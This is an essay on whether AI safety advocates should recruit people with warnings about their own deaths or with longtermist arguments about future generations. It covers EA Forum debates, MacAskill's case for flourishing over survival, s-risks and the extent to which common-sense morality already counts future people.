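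One person in the field said he would probably not be working on existential risk if he thought that only about ten times as many beings would live in the future as are alive today. Animal welfare and global poverty moved him more, so the case for working on existential risk had to be very strong before he would spend his career on it. If he recruited others only by warning them that they might die, he would be giving them a reason that had not been enough for him.

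Lifland had also found it suspicious that people should apparently work on AI whether or not they count future generations. But an event that kills everyone alive also prevents all later generations, so people who care about either group have good reason to prevent it. It would be much stranger if both outlooks led to the same ranking of causes and the same budget, because adding trillions of people to the calculation should change something. Lifland made this point about budgets, saying we should be very surprised if longtermism did not change what funders were willing to pay for.

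Recruiters who begin with philosophy can also be misleading, as Zabel feared, if they expect newcomers to end up working on existential risk. And it isn't dishonest for someone like Nanda to leave out longtermism, since he doesn't think his conclusions depend on it.

Lifland suggested introducing the risks first and making clear that many of them could happen fairly soon. The speaker can then add that these risks get such high priority partly because humanity could have a long future if it avoids them, perhaps comparing this with concern about climate change. Adding a sentence or two like this would answer most of the honesty objection, and Alexander could still open with the danger to the listener.

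### Saying more than that the risk is high

In another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer accepted that the risk is high enough to matter to people alive today and that this can motivate them to work on it. He still thought the movement should explain longtermism and its other principles. He published the post as an unfinished draft and gave it about a 50 per cent chance of being right.

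One of his reasons was that researchers might make good progress on reducing the risk, or find that it had been much smaller than they thought. Officials and funders who had joined because the risk was high might then leave, while a longtermist would still want to reduce whatever risk remained. The best way to help the future might also change, for instance to preserving peace between the great powers.

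He shared Nanda's concern that a movement that teaches newcomers only its conclusions may be slow to find better causes. He also feared that the movement would look alarmist, like the climate group Extinction Rebellion, but thought this point was more likely wrong than right.

Nanda, whose earlier post was one of the targets, replied that AI risk is very important and that longtermism makes it harder to persuade people of this. He called longtermism a niche philosophical position with some unsavoury conclusions. He said critics easily confuse it with neglecting people alive today, or with dropping everything to prevent a disaster with a 0.0001 per cent chance of happening, and he thought the latter deserved mockery. He also found it patronising to present concern for future people as a great moral discovery, because he thought the movement was really distinguished by its "empirical beliefs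 about killer robots".

The writer asked how the same idea could be both niche and too obvious to mention. Nanda admitted that he had conflated two ideas. The niche one is that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, and the obvious one is that future people matter at all. He accepted an intermediate view, that the long-term future matters a lot and gets too little attention, and said he would be glad if most of society agreed. But he thought that reducing existential risk was the main reliable way to affect the long-term future, and that the risk was high enough to justify this by ordinary moral standards. The writer answered that this might not always be so.

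A commenter agreed that the longer explanation would produce a more thoughtful movement, but said the writer had not shown that it would do more good overall. A mid-career virologist might spend years preventing pandemics without ever wanting to join a movement, and a short warning may be all they need. The longer explanation matters more for people who will decide which problems the movement works on next.

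### Killing most people or killing everyone

The two outlooks differ most clearly over pandemics. Suppose an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover each have a 1 per cent chance of happening. The pandemic would kill 99.99 per cent of people and the takeover would kill everyone. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the two are almost equally bad, with about 80 million expected deaths each. But the pandemic would leave 800,000 survivors, who might rebuild civilisation, so a longtermist would consider the takeover far worse. Someone who cares only about living people should therefore give pandemics more attention, relative to AI, than a longtermist does.

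Longtermists also have more reason to build refuges for a few survivors, but one commenter under Alexander's post pointed out that research on feeding people after a disaster could save a large share of the world's population. The commenter thought this research was probably very cost-effective for people alive today.

Another commenter noted that longtermists need the risk to fall to a low level and stay there. If humanity faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average, compared with about a thousand centuries at 0.1 per cent. Preventing one disaster is worth much less to a longtermist if another is likely to follow soon. Longtermists therefore have a reason to build institutions that could keep the risk low for thousands of years, whereas someone concerned only with people alive today needs them to work for a century at most.

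### Surviving and flourishing

In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill goes further and questions whether longtermists should concentrate on survival. He calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance that humanity survives, meaning that it avoids a near-worthless future, by the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve. If AI systems took over and their civilisation had no value, that would count as a failure to survive, even if they spared every human.

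Suppose the chance of survival this century is 80 per cent, and a future in which humanity survives is only 10 per cent as good as it could be. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. The gain from eliminating either problem completely would be:

Certain survival: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The best possible future, if we survive: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

On these numbers, the low quality of the future is a problem 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving. Raising that quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing that risk entirely.

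MacAskill warns that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. By his formula, the two problems are the same size when the chance of survival equals the quality of the future. If the quality is 10 per cent, they are the same size when the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares might put it that high, but few surveyed researchers do.

MacAskill thinks that a world like ours without its worst flaws, and with plenty of everything we now want, could still fall far short of the best possible future. Someone who counts only people alive today would make a very different calculation, because those people would mostly be delighted with such a world and their main problem would be surviving long enough to see it. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

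MacAskill also argues, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), that survival needs longtermists less because so many other people want it. Most people really don't want to die, he says, so the risk can be high only if rationality fails in some major way. He expects smaller disasters to make people act on that wish. By contrast, hardly anyone worries whether people in thousands of years will be making a subtle moral mistake. If Alexander is right that fear of death easily wins people over, longtermists have a good reason to leave survival to everyone else.

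One commenter asked why a major failure of rationality would be surprising, given that people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which will kill nearly all of them unless something else does first. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training and members of Congress proposed new laws. But few American voters treat AI as one of their most important issues, which suggests that the wish to survive does not reliably lead people to demand protection.

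MacAskill regards tractability, or how much people can achieve, as the weakest part of his case. He suggests working on problems including the concentration of power and the rights of digital beings. A commenter pointed out that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but could also leave humans vastly outnumbered and powerless. The same commenter thought that preventing extinction often seemed one of the most reliable ways to help the future, so longtermists have some reason to work on survival even if MacAskill is right about the size of the two problems.

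### Harms that no living person would suffer

Some longtermists worry most about s-risks, the risks of futures that contain enormous amounts of suffering. A civilisation might create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work without knowing or caring whether they suffer. It might take wild animals to other planets, where they would go on starving and eating each other. If this began two hundred years from now, nobody alive today would be a victim unless human lifespans became much longer, so warning people that AI could kill them would give them no reason to prevent it.

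Such futures can also make survival look less valuable, and perhaps worse than having no future if most minds would suffer. MacAskill expects digital minds to outnumber wild animals so greatly that the animals will hardly affect the total. But he agrees that survival could turn out badly, and adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is more likely to be going badly in general.

An outlook that counts everyone equally can even favour beings who would replace us. Commenters under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* discussed an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen imagined aliens who might do away with humanity but be happier on Earth than we could. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on their side. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer answered, "Okay, you've just met one." One commenter found this chilling. Most people would probably agree,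 and might trust a campaign against dangerous AI more if its reasons could never justify favouring AI over humanity.

### Fear and hope

A psychology professor agreed with Alexander that danger attracts attention, but thought that people who already understand the danger need a future to look forward to. Constant talk of doom can lead to burnout, fatalism and paralysis, and may leave them wondering what about humanity is worth saving. The professor thought longtermism could keep them cheerful by offering such a future.

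Hopeful visions might also reach people who are not moved by warnings. The professor suggested that devout Christians who expect an eternal afterlife may not find extinction personally frightening, but might welcome a future with many more souls to save. Two commenters who had grown up in the church doubted this. One remembered learning to think about one's own soul and leave the fate of others to God, though another recalled a father who wished he had given God more children. A further reply recommended appealing to stewardship, the idea of using God-given abilities wisely, which a speaker could apply to people alive today without mentioning the far future. The professor also warned that a future of machines spreading through space would put off many religious and conservative listeners, who might not think it worth saving.

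The professor called the appeal of hopeful visions an empirical question, and it is still open. Existing message tests measured first reactions, but burnout develops over months or years. To study burnout, researchers would need to follow AI safety workers over time and compare those who think mostly about disaster with those who also think about what they hope to achieve.

People can also find hope in the near future, such as a cure for cancer or their children growing up in a richer and healthier world. But speakers who use AI's benefits to cheer people up also give them reasons they might want AI sooner, which was one of MacAskill's worries. A speaker could avoid this by describing hopes that do not depend on superintelligence, or by explaining that the benefits will still be there if people take longer to make AI safe. The explanation will not satisfy listeners who are too old or ill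 to wait.

### What ordinary morality already includes

People who defend the framing can reply that few listeners really believe future people count for nothing. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, tlevin (2022) describes a student who said he cared about children going hungry today, not "hypothetical future people". tlevin asked him to imagine an official who spends a year designing a better kindergarten curriculum. Schools take six years to adopt it, so the five-year-olds who benefit were not yet born when the official designed it. If only people who already exist matter, the official should have improved the second-grade curriculum instead, which seems absurd.

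This persuaded the student that future people matter, but he still doubted that AI was as dangerous as tlevin claimed. He agreed that he would change his mind about priorities if he were convinced of the danger. One conversation is weak evidence, but it fits Nanda's view that believing that the risk is real is the hard step. It also suggests that speakers could mention future people without losing their audience.

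The philosopher Michael Plant called tlevin's examples uncharitable because they ignore the stronger versions of person-affecting views. tlevin answered that he was responding to what people actually say. He conceded that his examples show only that it is good to improve the lives of people who will exist, not that it is bad if people never come to exist, which longtermists consider the main loss from extinction. Counting everyone alive at the time of a takeover would give weight to a child born in 2040, but would give no extra weight to the last 800,000 survivors of a pandemic.

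Ordinary concern for others may be enough to motivate concern about AI if the risk is high. One commenter who taught introductory courses on effective altruism asked students how many deaths a risk amounts to in an average year. The commenter estimated that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a century amounts to about seven million deaths a year, roughly 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1 per cent chance amounts to 700,000, still more than malaria. At 0.1 per cent the figure is 70,000, and the commenter thought that more likely dangers would then deserve more resources. A longtermist would disagree, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the whole future could outweigh those dangers.
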